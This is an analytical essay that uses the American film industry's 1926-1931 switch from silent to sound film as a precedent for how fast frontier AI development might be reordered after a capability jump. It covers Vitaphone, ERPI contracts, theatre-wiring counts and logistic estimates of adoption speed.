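# The change from silent to sound film as a precedent for how fast AI development could be reordered

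## Sound film, Vitaphone and the comparison with AI

Between 1926 and 1931, the American film industry switched from silent films to films with recorded sound. Studios rebuilt their stages, theatres bought amplifiers and loudspeakers, and musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs. *Measuring the evolution of camera distance across a century of film* (2026) includes figures from the American Film Institute's catalogue showing that nearly all feature films were silent in 1927 and nearly all had sound in 1931.

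Hollywood's change from silent to sound film replaced one way of producing with another across a whole industry, so it may help in judging how fast AI development could change. A handful of companies build the leading AI models, using broadly similar methods. If a sudden advance made those methods uncompetitive, the companies might have to rebuild themselves as quickly as Hollywood did, and some might not survive. How well the comparison holds depends on the details of both industries.

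### Making and showing a silent film

A crew making a silent film recorded only pictures, so the director could shout instructions while the camera ran, musicians could play on set to put the actors in the mood, and the camera's noise did no harm. Dialogue appeared on title cards, which editors cut in between shots. To sell the film abroad, a distributor only had to translate the cards.

The theatre supplied the sound for a silent film. *Vitaphone Vaudeville, 1926-1930* (Hildreth, 2007) describes an evening with live music throughout, short films alongside the feature, and vaudeville performers (singers, comics and other variety acts) before and between the films. A large city theatre could pay for an orchestra, while a small-town one made do with an organ or a piano. The same film could therefore come with a much more lavish show in one theatre than in another.

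Most of the majors, as the largest companies were known, made films, distributed them and owned theatres. Distributors rented prints to theatre managers through regional offices called exchanges. A major could count on screens for its own pictures, but a smaller producer had to bargain for them, often with its competitors. Warner Bros. was in that weaker position in 1923, when it began borrowing heavily to buy showcase theatres and the old Vitagraph company, whose exchanges it wanted. According to Hildreth, it owed more than five million dollars by the time it had acquired Vitagraph. Owning theatres became a drawback for the majors once sound was an option, because they faced the cost of new theatre equipment as well as new stages.

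### How Vitaphone worked

Sound films were already more than three decades old when *The Jazz Singer* opened in 1927, as American Heritage's *Who the Hell Wants to Hear Actors Talk!?* (2025) points out. The early systems failed chiefly because they had no amplifier, and a mechanical phonograph was too quiet for even a 100-seat theatre. They also synchronized sound and picture poorly, and after enough disappointments studio heads came to expect talking pictures to lose money.

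The amplifier came from the telephone business. Western Electric made equipment for AT&T, and Bell Telephone Laboratories did AT&T's research. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of these events, begins with a demonstration at Yale in October 1922, when Edward Craft ran a film in step with an electrically recorded disc. The engineers there were more interested in the disc than in the film. By 1924 Bell's staff had improved the recording so much that the main phonograph companies licensed it, and Bell's staff went looking for other customers.

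Their system, which Warner Bros. leased in 1926 and named Vitaphone, used a microphone to turn the performers' sound into a varying electric current. Vacuum tubes, glass devices in which a weak signal controls a much stronger current, amplified it. The stronger current drove a stylus that cut a groove in soft wax, and a factory pressed hard discs from the wax. In the theatre, a needle in the disc's groove produced a small current, more tubes amplified it, and loudspeakers turned it back into sound. Hildreth writes that the sound could reach the back row of a 3,000-seat theatre.

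A standard reel held 1,000 feet of film and lasted about 11 minutes, since theatres ran film at about 90 feet a minute. Bell's engineers recorded the sound on one side of a sixteen-inch disc, which turned slowly enough, at 33⅓ revolutions a minute, to last the whole reel. One drive ran both the projector and the turntable, which kept the sound and picture together as long as the operator started both at the right mark. At the end of the reel, the operator switched to a second projector with its own disc and turned a dial that cut off the first needle and connected the second at the same volume.

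The engineers knew far more about telephones and records than about films. They first built the apparatus for film running at 75 feet a minute, which would have required changes to every projector connected to it, and corrected the error only after Warner Bros. became involved.

Recording on disc also changed the work on the set. In June 1925 a Western Electric crew moved into the Vitagraph studio in Brooklyn, built a box 50 feet square and 30 feet high inside the glass stage, and hung rugs on its walls to keep out noise. Nobody could cut and rejoin a groove like film, so a performance had to go right from start to finish. The cameraman, Ed DuPar, ran four cameras at once to get a variety of shots. A master camera held the wide view for the full ten minutes while the others took closer shots. Camera noise had also become a problem, so crews shut their cameras in soundproof booths, where the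 cameras could hardly move. Some of the first talkies looked stiffer than the silent films just before them.

Warner Bros. wanted sound film for recorded music, so that the owner of a small independent theatre could "buy his orchestra with his picture" and need no musicians in the house. Harry Warner, who ran the company's finances, meant to avoid dialogue, the use that later overturned film-making. He thought the public would no more go to a talking picture than he would. *Don Juan* (1926) therefore had a recorded score and no dialogue. *The Jazz Singer* added a few passages of singing and speech, and *Lights of New York* (1928) was the first conventional film with dialogue throughout.

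The rival method, sound-on-film, put the soundtrack on the film strip. The recording equipment turned the current from the microphone into a pattern of light and photographed it as a narrow track beside the pictures. In the projector, a lamp shone through the track onto a light-sensitive cell, which turned the pattern back into current for the same kind of amplifier and loudspeaker. Fox Film introduced its version, Movietone, in 1927, using work from Theodore Case's laboratory.

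Sound-on-film was noisy because of grain in the film stock and dust on the track. Warner Bros. preferred discs partly for this reason and partly because people were already familiar with records. But discs wore out after 20 plays, and the wrong one could be played with a film. Cayuga Museum's *Movietone vs. Vitaphone* includes gossip that one of Case's employees passed on in December 1926 about a Vitaphone show in which the tenor Giovanni Martinelli opened his mouth to sing and the audience heard Roy Smeck's banjo. Studios issued films in both formats until exhibitors had made clear that they preferred sound-on-film. Warner Bros., whose Vitaphone system had begun the change to sound, became the last studio to drop discs in 1931.

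An industry's production regime consists of its methods, equipment, skills, contracts and firms. *The Birth of the Talkies* recounts the worries of the studio heads who turned Bell's engineers away in the mid-1920s, which covered most of the film industry's production regime. The studios would have to build sound stages and equip theatres. They already had millions of dollars tied up in silent pictures. Foreign sales depended on title cards, and the stars they had made famous at great expense had no training in speaking lines.

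### How companies make AI models

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the best current level. The work has three main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch of errors. Pretraining occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then makes the model useful. People or automatic checks score its answers and its success at tasks such as programming, and the developer adjusts the model further to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In deployment, the developer runs the finished model on its servers for customers.

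The balance among these stages has been shifting, with improvements coming increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. The assessment itself, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), adds that several developers have adopted inference-time scaling, which uses more computing power per answer so that the model can work on a problem for longer. It also says that developers routinely use AI tools to write training code, help design hardware and generate artificial training data. Any new regime would therefore replace methods that are already changing.

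According to a commentary that Willison (2026) posted in June, developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins fall.

A new production regime in AI, comparable to sound in film, would require an advance that left the existing three stages, or the assets built around them, unable to compete. A larger model made through the same stages is comparable to a better silent film. In one hypothetical case, someone might find a way of learning that needs so little data and computing power that the biggest data centres stop being an advantage, which would threaten the value of existing equipment. In another, AI systems might take over research so fully that a large human research staff no longer helps a company keep up, which would threaten the value of existing skills.

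### The claim under test

A capability jump is a sudden gain in what a technology can do, large enough to make existing methods uncompetitive. The claim drawn from Hollywood is that if one occurred in AI, two things would follow:

- New methods would replace the present methods of AI development, across the frontier developers, within about three years.
- The jump would sink many of the established developers, in the sense that they would close, sell themselves in distress or stop training frontier models.

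The three-year figure follows the film history. *The Uncertainty of Sound*, the introduction to a study of the American transition, reports that the major studios jointly committed to sound in 1928 and that sound production was standardised by 1931. The claim about AI concerns what would happen after a capability jump, so it could be true even if no such jump comes.

Popular histories support both halves. Deems Taylor wrote in 1943 that *The Jazz Singer* had upended the industry and made silent pictures obsolete. Alexander Walker, in 1979, thought no entire industry had ever retooled so fast, even in wartime. Academic historians have mostly disagreed. Douglas Gomery divided the change into invention, innovation and diffusion (the spread of a working technology among its users), and found that the major studios had planned each step and emerged with more profit and power. *The Uncertainty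 of Sound* takes a position between them, arguing that the studios had a master plan but scrambled to cope as audiences upset it. It sides with Gomery on the survival of firms, however, and holds that no studio closed because of sound.

If that is right, the precedent could support the claim about speed but count against the claim about survival. An industry can replace its methods in three years and keep its leading firms if those firms can buy the new equipment and hire people who know how to use it. The two claims therefore need separate evidence, and the evidence from film is hard to interpret because the Depression began in the middle of the change.

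### Earlier comparisons between AI and the talkies

People in and around the film business often mention the arrival of sound when they discuss AI, but they nearly always discuss AI as a tool for making films. In *Hollywood's AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter* (2026), the producer Cary Woods lists sound with digital cameras and computer-generated imagery as advances that left the need for creative vision intact, and he argues for experiment within limits on the use of artists' work. Vanity Fair's *The Elephant in the Room* (2025) is more uneasy. It reports that Hollywood has reinvented itself with each technology since the talkies, but that this one comes with lawsuits and "feels different". Northeastern University (2024) interviewed Tomas Elliott, a scholar who looks to film history, including the anxiety over sound, for clues to AI's effect on entertainment. Utopai Studios,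 an AI film company, uses the story of the cameras in their booths in *What Can Film History Teach Us About AI Filmmaking?* to explain why the first years of a new technique are awkward.

*Technology will take our jobs?* (Letzing, 2026) follows Ramon Novarro, a silent film star and former singing waiter whose voice gave him a second career in talkies. Letzing concludes that some workers adapt and others do not. That may well be true, but it concerns people whose work AI might do and has no bearing on how quickly the companies that build AI would have to change their own methods.

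*This is why we can't have nice things*, by the newsletter writer benn, makes a closer comparison, likening AI developers to expensive film studios that constantly need the next hit. A cloud-computing company has data centres that rivals cannot copy overnight, whereas a model is a file, and a competitor can release a better or cheaper one without warning. The essay repeats benn's earlier line about large language models (LLMs): "Every LLM vendor is eighteen months from dead". This bears on whether developers would survive a jump, but in the comparison no new technology changes how the studios make films.

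Broader historical surveys have studied other technologies or asked different questions. Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and fifty years of computing. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, searched 37 technological trends for abrupt jumps, with AI in mind, and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Because that search began from likely candidates, it could not show how common jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to estimate this using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. It judged that 12 of them had a big discontinuity and estimated that perhaps 4 would pass Grace's stricter test. It gave AI a rough 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity.

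Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, lists film among the 50 technologies and marks it "Probably not" a discontinuity, with a comment that mentions flipbooks, Chaplin and computer effects but not sound. That is defensible as a judgement about technical progress, since recording and amplification had improved over many years before Hollywood wanted them. But it is little guide to how fast an industry can reorganise once it wants a new technology. A reader made a similar objection beneath the post, arguing that it is more useful to ask whether a change was abrupt for the large groups that had to make decisions about it. Those groups were the studios and theatre owners in the case of sound film, and would be the frontier developers in the case of AI. Published comparisons of sound film and AI are hard to find.

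This comparison requires dating the change to sound, measuring its speed and finding what set the pace. It also requires separating the studio failures and job losses caused by sound from those caused by the Depression. Comparing Hollywood with industries that changed more slowly or more quickly can then show how unusual it was. The last steps are to match the parts of the film industry to those of AI development, measure how fast AI developers have changed their methods so far, and use the results to forecast how fast AI development could be reordered.

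## Choosing the start and end dates, and measuring the speed

The American film industry's change to sound took between eighteen months and almost nine years, depending on which events mark its start and end. Gomery, in *The Coming of Sound*, allows 24 months for soundproofing the stages, wiring the theatres and overcoming the technical problems. EBSCO's *Sound Technology Revolutionizes the Motion-Picture Industry* dates the transformation from 1926 to 1930. Such a change has no natural first or last day, so a figure like "three years" means little without its start and end dates.

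### When to start the clock

The earliest reasonable start date falls in the laboratory stage, with Edward Craft's demonstration at Yale in October 1922. New World Encyclopedia's *Motion picture (sound film)* places the first commercial screening of fully synchronized films in New York in April 1923. These were short films made with Phonofilm, Lee de Forest's sound-on-film system, and the large studios carried on as before.

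Warner Bros. opened *Don Juan*, with its recorded score, on 6 August 1926. That is a suitable start date for measuring how long the industry took to respond once good equipment was on show. Popular accounts usually begin with *The Jazz Singer*, which opened on 6 October 1927, but that choice relies on hindsight. In February 1927, a manager at Western Electric estimated that theatres would need about 200 amplifiers a year. According to Donald Crafton's *Battle of the Giants*, a chapter of the study that *The Uncertainty of Sound* introduces, the estimate was accurate for 1927 and far too low after that.

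The last candidate for the start date is when the major studios committed to sound. Five large producers had agreed in February 1927 to wait a year and choose a sound system together. On 11 May 1928, Paramount and other large studios signed contracts with Electrical Research Products, Inc. (ERPI), the Western Electric subsidiary that licensed and installed sound equipment. First National and Universal did not sign until July, and Columbia did not sign until September. Warner Bros. and Fox had been making sound films for well over a year by May 1928, so using that start date leaves out the two companies that moved first.

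### When to stop it

The release of a studio's last silent film is an obvious end date, but that film is hard to identify because definitions of "silent" differ. Silent Era, a reference website, lists *The Kiss*, which premiered on 15 November 1929, as MGM's last completely silent film, but it had a recorded musical accompaniment. If such films are excluded, the last silent feature from a major studio was probably Universal's *Points West*, a western from August 1929.

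Other studios made silent versions of their talking films, which makes it harder to say when silent production ended. Fox announced in March 1929 that it would make no more silent films, but went back to issuing both versions in August, according to *The Big Hedge*, another chapter of Crafton's study. Gomery writes that Hollywood was producing only talkies by the autumn of 1930. *Three Seasons*, also by Crafton, gives a more cautious date of spring 1931 for when silent production had definitely stopped.

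Two more possible end dates are July 1930, by which time about half of theatres had sound (calculated below), and the end of 1931, by which time new installations had almost ceased. The table gives the number of years from each start date to each end date, taking "autumn" as 1 October.

| Start | MGM's last silent film (November 1929) | Half of theatres wired (about July 1930) | Only talkies in production (autumn 1930) | Wiring stalled (end of 1931) |
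|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonofilm screening (April 1923) | 6.6 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| *Don Juan* (August 1926) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| *The Jazz Singer* (October 1927) | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Majors' contracts (May 1928) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

Starting from Craft's demonstration would add six months to the top row. The familiar figure of three years is the time from *The Jazz Singer* to the autumn of 1930. Theatres look slightly quicker than studios in the table only because it measures theatres to the halfway point and studios to a complete change in production. A fair comparison would use the share of theatres and the share of production that had changed at each date.

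### The number of wired theatres

A wired theatre was one equipped to play recorded sound with the picture. Besides the count in *Battle of the Giants*, at least two others survive from the trade press. *American Movie Audiences of the 1930s* (Butsch, 2001) reprints figures from the *Film Daily Year Book*. It gives only the year for each figure, but they appear to be January counts, because *Motion Pictures Statistics To Date* (Golden, 1935) dates the same 1935 figure to 1 January. The table therefore moves each figure back to the previous December. The count in the *Motion Picture Almanac* (1932) includes Canada.

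| End of year | *Battle of the Giants* | Share of 21,739 theatres | Butsch | Motion Picture Almanac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 12 | 0.1% | 20 | – |
| 1927 | 157 | 0.7% | 100 | – |
| 1928 | 4,046 | 19% | 800 | about 1,000 |
| 1929 | 8,000 | 37% | 8,860 | 9,350 |
| 1930 | 13,206 | 61% | 13,128 | 13,780 |
| 1931 | 13,880 | 64% | 13,880 | 13,998 |

The shares are based on the 21,739 theatres that the Film Boards of Trade, the distributors' local associations, counted in spring 1931. The Almanac's figure for 1928 is its total of 21,000 theatres minus its 20,000 silent ones.

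The spread of a technology often follows an S-shaped path, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last users come in. The usual formula for such a path is the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here p is the share of users who have the technology at time t, m is the date at which half of them have it, and k sets how steep the curve is. Taking the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) turns the curve into a straight line with slope k. For the shares at the end of 1928, 1929 and 1930, this gives −1.48, −0.54 and 0.44. The values rise by 0.93 and then 0.98, so k is about 0.96 a year. The transformed value is −2.20 at 10% and 2.20 at 90%, a difference of 4.39. Dividing this by 0.96 gives about 4.6 years to go from 10% to 90%.

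On this curve, a tenth of theatres had sound in April 1928, half had it in July 1930 and nine-tenths would have had it by November 1932. The curve comes within half a percentage point of the three shares it was fitted to, but this is a weak test because the formula has two adjustable numbers and only three points to match.

If theatres had kept to the curve, 80% of them, or about 17,400, would have had sound at the end of 1931, but only 13,880 did. Theatre owners had added 5,206 installations during 1930 and added only 674 in 1931. The curve is also too high for the end of 1927, when it implies that 8% of theatres had sound and the recorded share was under 1%. Wiring started later than a logistic curve would suggest, went very quickly for about two years and then nearly stopped with thousands of theatres still silent. Western Electric estimated that the rest might take another four years.

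### Weak points in the theatre figures

The 1928 total matters most to the calculation and is the least reliable number. ERPI had installed 1,046 systems by the end of that year, and *Battle of the Giants* adds an estimated 3,000 installed by ERPI's competitors. But the same chapter also says that only 5% of the country's theatres were wired, which fits the ERPI systems alone. *The Birth of the Talkies* likewise gives 1,046 as the number of theatres showing sound films.

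With 1,046 in place of 4,046, the refitted curve takes 2.6 years to rise from 10% to 90%, instead of 4.6. It also fits poorly, putting the share at the end of 1929 at 26%, well below the recorded 37%. The smooth progress from 19% to 37% to 61% therefore depends on the estimate.

The claim that 3,000 theatres had competing systems capable of synchronized sound is doubtful. Only about 400 theatres were showing sound pictures in July 1928, and equipment from ERPI's main rival, RCA, began to arrive in small quantities around November. Many smaller suppliers connected a phonograph to a theatre's public address system to play background music that was not synchronized with the film. However, *Battle of the Giants* reports that Western Electric's share of the theatre market fell below half at some time in 1928, which would require more than a thousand rival systems of some kind. The number of theatres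 that could show a talking picture properly seems more likely to have been nearer 1,000 than 4,000. If so, most of the wiring took place in 1929 and 1930.

Closures distort the later figures, because each silent theatre that closed raised the share of theatres with sound without any new installation. In Butsch's table, the number of silent theatres fell by 4,030 between January 1931 and January 1932, while the number with sound rose by only 752. Most of the silent theatres that disappeared had therefore closed or dropped out of the count without buying equipment. Butsch puts total closures between 1928 and 1935 at about seven thousand, a third of the country's cinemas. How many closed because of sound, and how many because of the Depression, is a separate question.

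The Almanac lists 5,295 silent theatres at the end of 1931, but 3,757 of them were "dark", meaning closed. Its totals for sound theatres do not quite add up, but on either reading between 88% and 90% of the theatres still open had sound. With closed theatres included, the share had appeared stuck at 64%. Among open theatres, the rise from a tenth to nine-tenths took between three and four years.

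This may also explain why later accounts give such high figures. Macmillan's *Augmenting Images with Sound*, a textbook page, reports that nearly 85% of twenty thousand theatres were showing talkies by 1931. That would be about 17,000 theatres, some 3,000 more than the highest count in the table, but 85% would be a reasonable share of the theatres that were open. It is just as hard to tell when the last silent theatres disappeared. Butsch's table shows none left in 1935, but the Film Boards of Trade estimates reprinted by Golden still include 1,938 that year.

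A third difficulty is that a count of theatres gives a picture palace and a village hall the same weight. Three-quarters of the most important big-city theatres already had sound at the end of 1928. The Almanac gives an average of 1,200 seats for a wired theatre at the end of 1929 and 630 for a silent one. At those averages, wired theatres had nearly 60% of the seats but made up little more than 40% of the theatres. The Almanac's averages are rough. They imply that the number of seats with sound fell slightly during 1930, although the number of theatres with sound rose by almost half. But *Film Daily* described the same pattern in March 1931, reporting that practically every large house had sound and that nearly all those still looking for equipment were small earners. Measured by seats or ticket sales, then, sound spread faster than the theatre counts suggest.

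Audiences also showed their preference long before most theatres had converted. *Boom to Bust*, another chapter by Crafton, quotes the *Film Daily Year Book*'s description of July 1928, when theatres wired for sound were enjoying a "heyday" and unwired ones "were fighting with their backs to the wall". Fewer than 2% of theatres were showing sound pictures that month.

### Silent and sound features

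The studios' output changed much more abruptly. *Hollywood goes for sound* (Fisher, 2001) has the most detailed breakdown, using figures for the seven largest companies from Joel Finler's book *The Hollywood Story*.

| Type of feature | 1928 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 220 (75%) | 38 (13%) |
| Recorded music and effects only | 41 (14%) | 36 (12%) |
| Part-talking | 23 (8%) | 50 (17%) |
| All-talking | 10 (3%) | 166 (57%) |
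| Total | 294 | 290 |

Total output hardly changed as the studios replaced silent films with sound films. Warner Bros. released all ten of the all-talking features of 1928. In 1929, according to *The Birth of the Talkies*, Paramount released 49 sound features and Fox 47, not far behind the 67 from Warner Bros. and First National, which Warner Bros. by then controlled.

The definition of a sound film matters a lot for 1928, when a quarter of the majors' features had some recorded sound but only 3% had dialogue throughout. *The New Entertainment Vitamin, 1928–1929* describes producers adding music, effects or a little talk to sell a picture as a sound film while they worked out how to make better ones. A studio could do that to a finished silent film without changing its methods much. All-talking features are therefore better evidence of new ways of working, and their share rose from 3% to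 57% in one year.

Finler's breakdown stops at 1929, but two other sources cover 1930. *Evidence study no. 25 of the motion picture industry* (1935) estimates that 99% of the pictures made that year had sound. Follows, a film-data researcher, used a database of 175,135 features from around the world and found some synchronized sound in 2.3% of American films in 1927, 71.8% in 1929 and 96.9% in 1930. His 1929 share is lower than the majors' 87%, probably because his data include small producers, who kept making silent films longer.

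A logistic curve fitted to Follows's three figures, with each year's total placed at midyear, rises from 10% to 90% in about 1.8 years. Half of new American features had sound by about the start of February 1929, and half of the theatres could play it about eighteen months later.

Because of that gap, the studios had two kinds of customer, and they supplied both. In the last quarter of the 1928–29 season, 114 of the 200 films released were still silent only. *The Big Hedge* reports that the studios announced 504 films for the following season, of which 43 would be silent only, 360 would come in both silent and sound versions, and only about a hundred would have no silent version. Yearly counts like Finler's can therefore make the break with silent film look more complete than it was, because a film counted as a talkie may have been rented in its silent version, with title cards, by half the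 country's theatres.

Despite the announced silent versions, theatres without sound were struggling by February 1930 to find enough silent films to fill their programmes, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *On This Day in History, March 2* (2012). At the start of that year, only 8,860 of 23,000 theatres had sound equipment, so the shortage affected more than half of the country's theatres.

### Choosing a measure

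Production changed faster than exhibition on every like-for-like comparison. The share with sound rose from 10% to 90% in about 1.8 years for new features and in 2.6 to 4.6 years for theatres, depending on which 1928 count is used. The studios' equipment was ready even sooner. According to *The Big Hedge*, the main producers could release talking films by the end of 1928, less than eight months after the majors signed with ERPI.

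The claim about AI concerns the companies that make the product, so the relevant figures are those for studios. It also counts from a jump in capability, before anyone has decided how to respond. The closest match in film is the three years from *The Jazz Singer* to all-sound production in the autumn of 1930. Counting from the contracts of May 1928 gives 2.4 years, but that measures only how long large firms need to change once they have decided to.

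The theatre figures are more useful for judging how quickly a new product reaches its users. The share of open theatres with sound is the best guide to what audiences could see, while the share of all theatres, including closed ones, better shows how many businesses failed to make the change. An exhibitor could not have relied on either figure for early warning, because unwired theatres had already been losing customers for two years by the time half of the theatres had sound.

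The earlier dates show how much warning the studios had. A studio head who took *Don Juan* seriously had 14 months before *The Jazz Singer* and 21 months before the majors signed. One who had paid attention to Phonofilm had five years, but would have had to explain why it deserved more attention than the failed systems before it. Of the four starting dates, only the signing of the contracts would have looked at the time like the start of an industry-wide change. The date of *The Jazz Singer* became famous afterwards because the film proved important, and a forecaster would find it much harder to pick out the equivalent event in AI while it was happening.

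## Finding out what set the pace in Hollywood

Most of the large studios put off adopting sound for more than a year, but were ready to release talking films within months of signing contracts to use it. Any explanation of Hollywood's pace therefore has to account for both the delay and the speed that followed.

### Why the majors waited

Under a contract of April 1926, Warner Bros. at first had the sole right to license Western Electric's system to other studios. The larger companies did not want to pay a small competitor for permission to make films. Adolph Zukor, the head of Paramount, tried to become a partner instead. In August 1926 he and Harry Warner tentatively agreed to run Vitaphone together, but the deal had fallen through by November. According to *Battle of the Giants*, Zukor then told Western Electric that he would negotiate only alongside the other major producers.

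Western Electric had also lost patience with Warner Bros. It wanted to supply as many theatres as possible, and John Otterson, who soon became ERPI's president, thought Warner Bros. cared more about equipping its own. In January 1927, Western Electric set up ERPI to deal with the film industry directly. ERPI still needed Warner Bros.' consent to license another studio, so it threatened to sue, claiming that Vitaphone had broken the contract by resisting a licence for Fox. Warner Bros. gave way in May. The new agreement ended the studio's exclusive rights. *Enticing the Audience*, another chapter of Crafton's study, dates it to 4 August 1927.

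On 17 February 1927, five other producers (Paramount, First National, Universal, Producers Distributing Corporation and MGM's parent company, Loew's) adopted what *Film Daily* called the Five-Cornered Agreement. A committee with one member from each company would spend a year testing the competing systems and then choose one for all five. The published text emphasised standard equipment and the public benefits of cooperation. In practice, the five were using their combined buying power to make Western Electric compete with RCA, the radio company, which was promoting a sound-on-film system developed by General Electric and later named Photophone.

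The studios gave up little by waiting in 1927, because Vitaphone was struggling. Warner Bros. had planned to install 350 machines during the year, but only 51 were in use in March. Theatres had to pay Vitaphone ten cents per seat each week, regardless of attendance, and some managers decided that the films were not worth the fee. The Metropolitan in Washington cancelled the service in June, and the Mark Strand in Brooklyn dropped it too. In Atlanta it lasted three months. A studio head looking at the box office that summer could reasonably have concluded that the novelty was wearing off.

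ERPI's engineers were taking up to six weeks to wire a single theatre, and its amplifiers still had noisy tubes and a persistent hum. While the five producers deliberated, ERPI worked on these faults, prepared its factory for larger orders and paid ASCAP, the society that collected royalties for composers, a million dollars for the film rights to its members' music. The producers' agreement postponed the majors' conversion, but they began with better equipment and a supplier that was closer to being ready.

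### How ERPI beat RCA

In January 1928, the committee's technical experts approved Western Electric's disc and film systems and RCA's system. The committee disbanded a month later without choosing among them.

The committee's members acknowledged that RCA's equipment was less cumbersome, held synchronization better and came on more favourable financial terms. Paramount was leaning towards RCA. It had used General Electric's equipment to add engine noise to *Wings*, its 1927 film about fighter pilots, and in March 1928, under an informal agreement with RCA, it planned soundtracks for all 25 of its films for the coming season. But the equipment kept breaking down when *Wings* went on tour, and RCA had hardly begun to manufacture it.

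ERPI had 450 field engineers and was by then wiring a theatre a day. Zukor needed sound quickly in Publix, Paramount's large theatre chain, and he wanted music from the Victor record company, which had already signed with ERPI. Choosing ERPI also let Paramount postpone the choice between discs and film, since ERPI supplied both. Paramount abandoned RCA and signed with ERPI alongside other large studios on 11 May. The majors paid more to get a supplier that could deliver. *Sound motion pictures* (1929) puts the signing on 14 May, but the difference doesn't affect the pace.

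RCA then bought into the film business. Through the financier Joseph Kennedy, it had gained control of FBO, a small studio, and about 200 vaudeville theatres by late October, and it combined the studio and theatres as RKO. While briefly in charge of First National, Kennedy had also tried to sign it with RCA, but its directors forced him to sign with ERPI.

### What the studios agreed to

ERPI's contract was 27 pages long and lasted until 1944. The royalty varied, but the basic rate was $500 for every ten minutes of running time, with a minimum of $50,000 a year. A studio would therefore have owed $4,500 in royalties on a 90-minute feature, roughly 1% of the $422,000 that Warner Bros. spent making *The Jazz Singer*. It took about eleven such features a year to reach the minimum. The majors released several dozen, but a producer making only four would have paid $12,500 for each.

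Every licensee paid the same rates, so no studio could use its size to win a discount. Studios also had to share their own sound patents and improvements with ERPI. ERPI tried to keep its customers' equipment equally capable as well. When studios that recorded on disc complained that sound-on-film gave their competitors an advantage outdoors, ERPI built disc recorders into two-ton vans that could go anywhere with a road.

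These terms encouraged the studios to move together, because a studio would have saved nothing on the licence by waiting and would have had trouble keeping a technical lead if it went first. Signing was an inexpensive way for a large studio to prepare for sound, and it did not oblige anyone to stop making silent films. *The Uncertainty of Sound* describes Paramount as eager to begin, while MGM preferred to see whether the public response would justify the cost.

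### Wiring the theatres

Demand for sound then grew faster than Western Electric could build the equipment. In April 1928, before the majors had signed, Warner Bros. was complaining about late installations. By July, twice as many independent exhibitors had signed contracts with ERPI as there were theatres showing sound films. Western Electric enlarged its factory at Hawthorne, Illinois, and by August a thousand people were working there in shifts around the clock, but orders were still six months behind.

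At one theatre a day, ERPI would have needed nearly sixty years to wire every theatre in the country for sound. It averaged about 2.4 installations a day in 1928 and 5.8 a day in 1929, but most American theatres could not have been converted by 1931 unless its competitors were installing systems too.

Harvard Business Reports (1930) contains an unusually detailed account of how one theatre manager decided whether to install sound. His theatre, called the Clayton in the account (an invented name), had 2,000 seats and stood in a rich suburb of Cleveland. In November 1928 its revenue and profit were both rising with silent films. But theatres with sound were drawing "an abnormal attendance", and the largest theatre in the suburb had installed sound equipment in October.

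If the manager ordered before December, he could get RCA's equipment from mid-February 1929 or Western Electric's from July. RCA quoted $15,500 for a system that played both discs and film, and Harvard Business Reports gives Western Electric's price as $15,000. The manager thought RCA's sound was better, but he chose Western Electric after also considering the contracts and the large producers' policies. The longer wait mattered less because he had already booked films until mid-September 1929, and most of them were silent.

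He expected sound to add about $1,000 a week to his running costs, although the items he listed come to $920. Depreciation and interest on the equipment accounted for only $80. Film rental would rise by $350, and the projectionists' union required him to double the crew and raise wages, which added $190. Harvard Business Reports also notes that he found the extra revenue hard to forecast. Cheaper machines alone would not have made sound affordable, especially for a small theatre that had to spread the cost of its projectionists over a few hundred seats.

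### Equipment that could play anyone's films

In the summer of 1928, a theatre owner who bought cheaper sound equipment from one of ERPI's competitors risked losing the major studios' films. ERPI's licences required producers to distribute their soundtracks only for equipment that matched the quality of ERPI's own, and ERPI reserved the right to judge which equipment qualified.

The technical obstacle was small. The soundtrack on some RCA prints was 0.1 inches wide, and Western Electric's was 0.08. When *The King of Kings* opened at a Western Electric theatre on Broadway in July with an RCA track, the sound was distorted until ERPI's engineers replaced a part in the projectors. RCA soon adopted the narrower track and demonstrated in August that its projectors could play Western Electric films.

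The legal obstacle lasted until the autumn. In Detroit and in Madison, Wisconsin, theatre owners sued distributors who refused to supply First National's *Lilac Time* to theatres with other makes of equipment. According to The Film Daily's yearbook (1929), distributors themselves disliked turning business away and feared that refusing would help Western Electric and RCA monopolise the market. In October, MGM and First National said they would serve any theatre whose sound was good enough. Otterson conceded the point later that month, and at the end of December he in effect told the studios to supply anyone.

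In *General Talking P. Corp. v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*, a 1937 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, a manufacturer competing with ERPI was still alleging that restrictive licences had cost it more than half of its market. But competing suppliers sold a great deal of equipment once their customers could get the majors' films, and they equipped about two-thirds of the theatres that gained sound during 1930.

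Competition also brought down prices. In February 1927, ERPI set the price of an installation at $12,000. After losing its majority of the market, it advertised systems at $5,500 for disc or film and $7,000 for both. The Clayton's quotation of $15,000 suggests that large theatres paid much more, or that the cuts came later than November 1928. In August 1929, RCA offered to wire a theatre for $2,995 if the manager booked a block of 26 films from the small studio Tiffany-Stahl, and 2,460 theatres had accepted by February 1930.

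The lowest price was thus a quarter of ERPI's original one, although this comparison makes RCA's offer look better than it was, because its customers also had to commit to the films. Credit reduced the first payment further. A Western Electric advertisement in The Film Daily offered small theatres equipment for a modest deposit and as little as $30 a week over three years, which comes to $4,680 excluding the deposit.

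### Borrowed money and full theatres

The studios could pay for all this partly because lenders were willing. *Boom to Bust* describes banks and brokers eager to issue film companies' shares and bonds, and to lend against their theatres and the rising value of the land beneath them. Sound was also bringing in money while the studios were still paying for it. Running the film business cost 22.5% more in 1929 than in 1928, according to Will Hays, the head of the producers' trade association, but one statistical firm estimated that the industry's profits rose by 160.6% over the same period.

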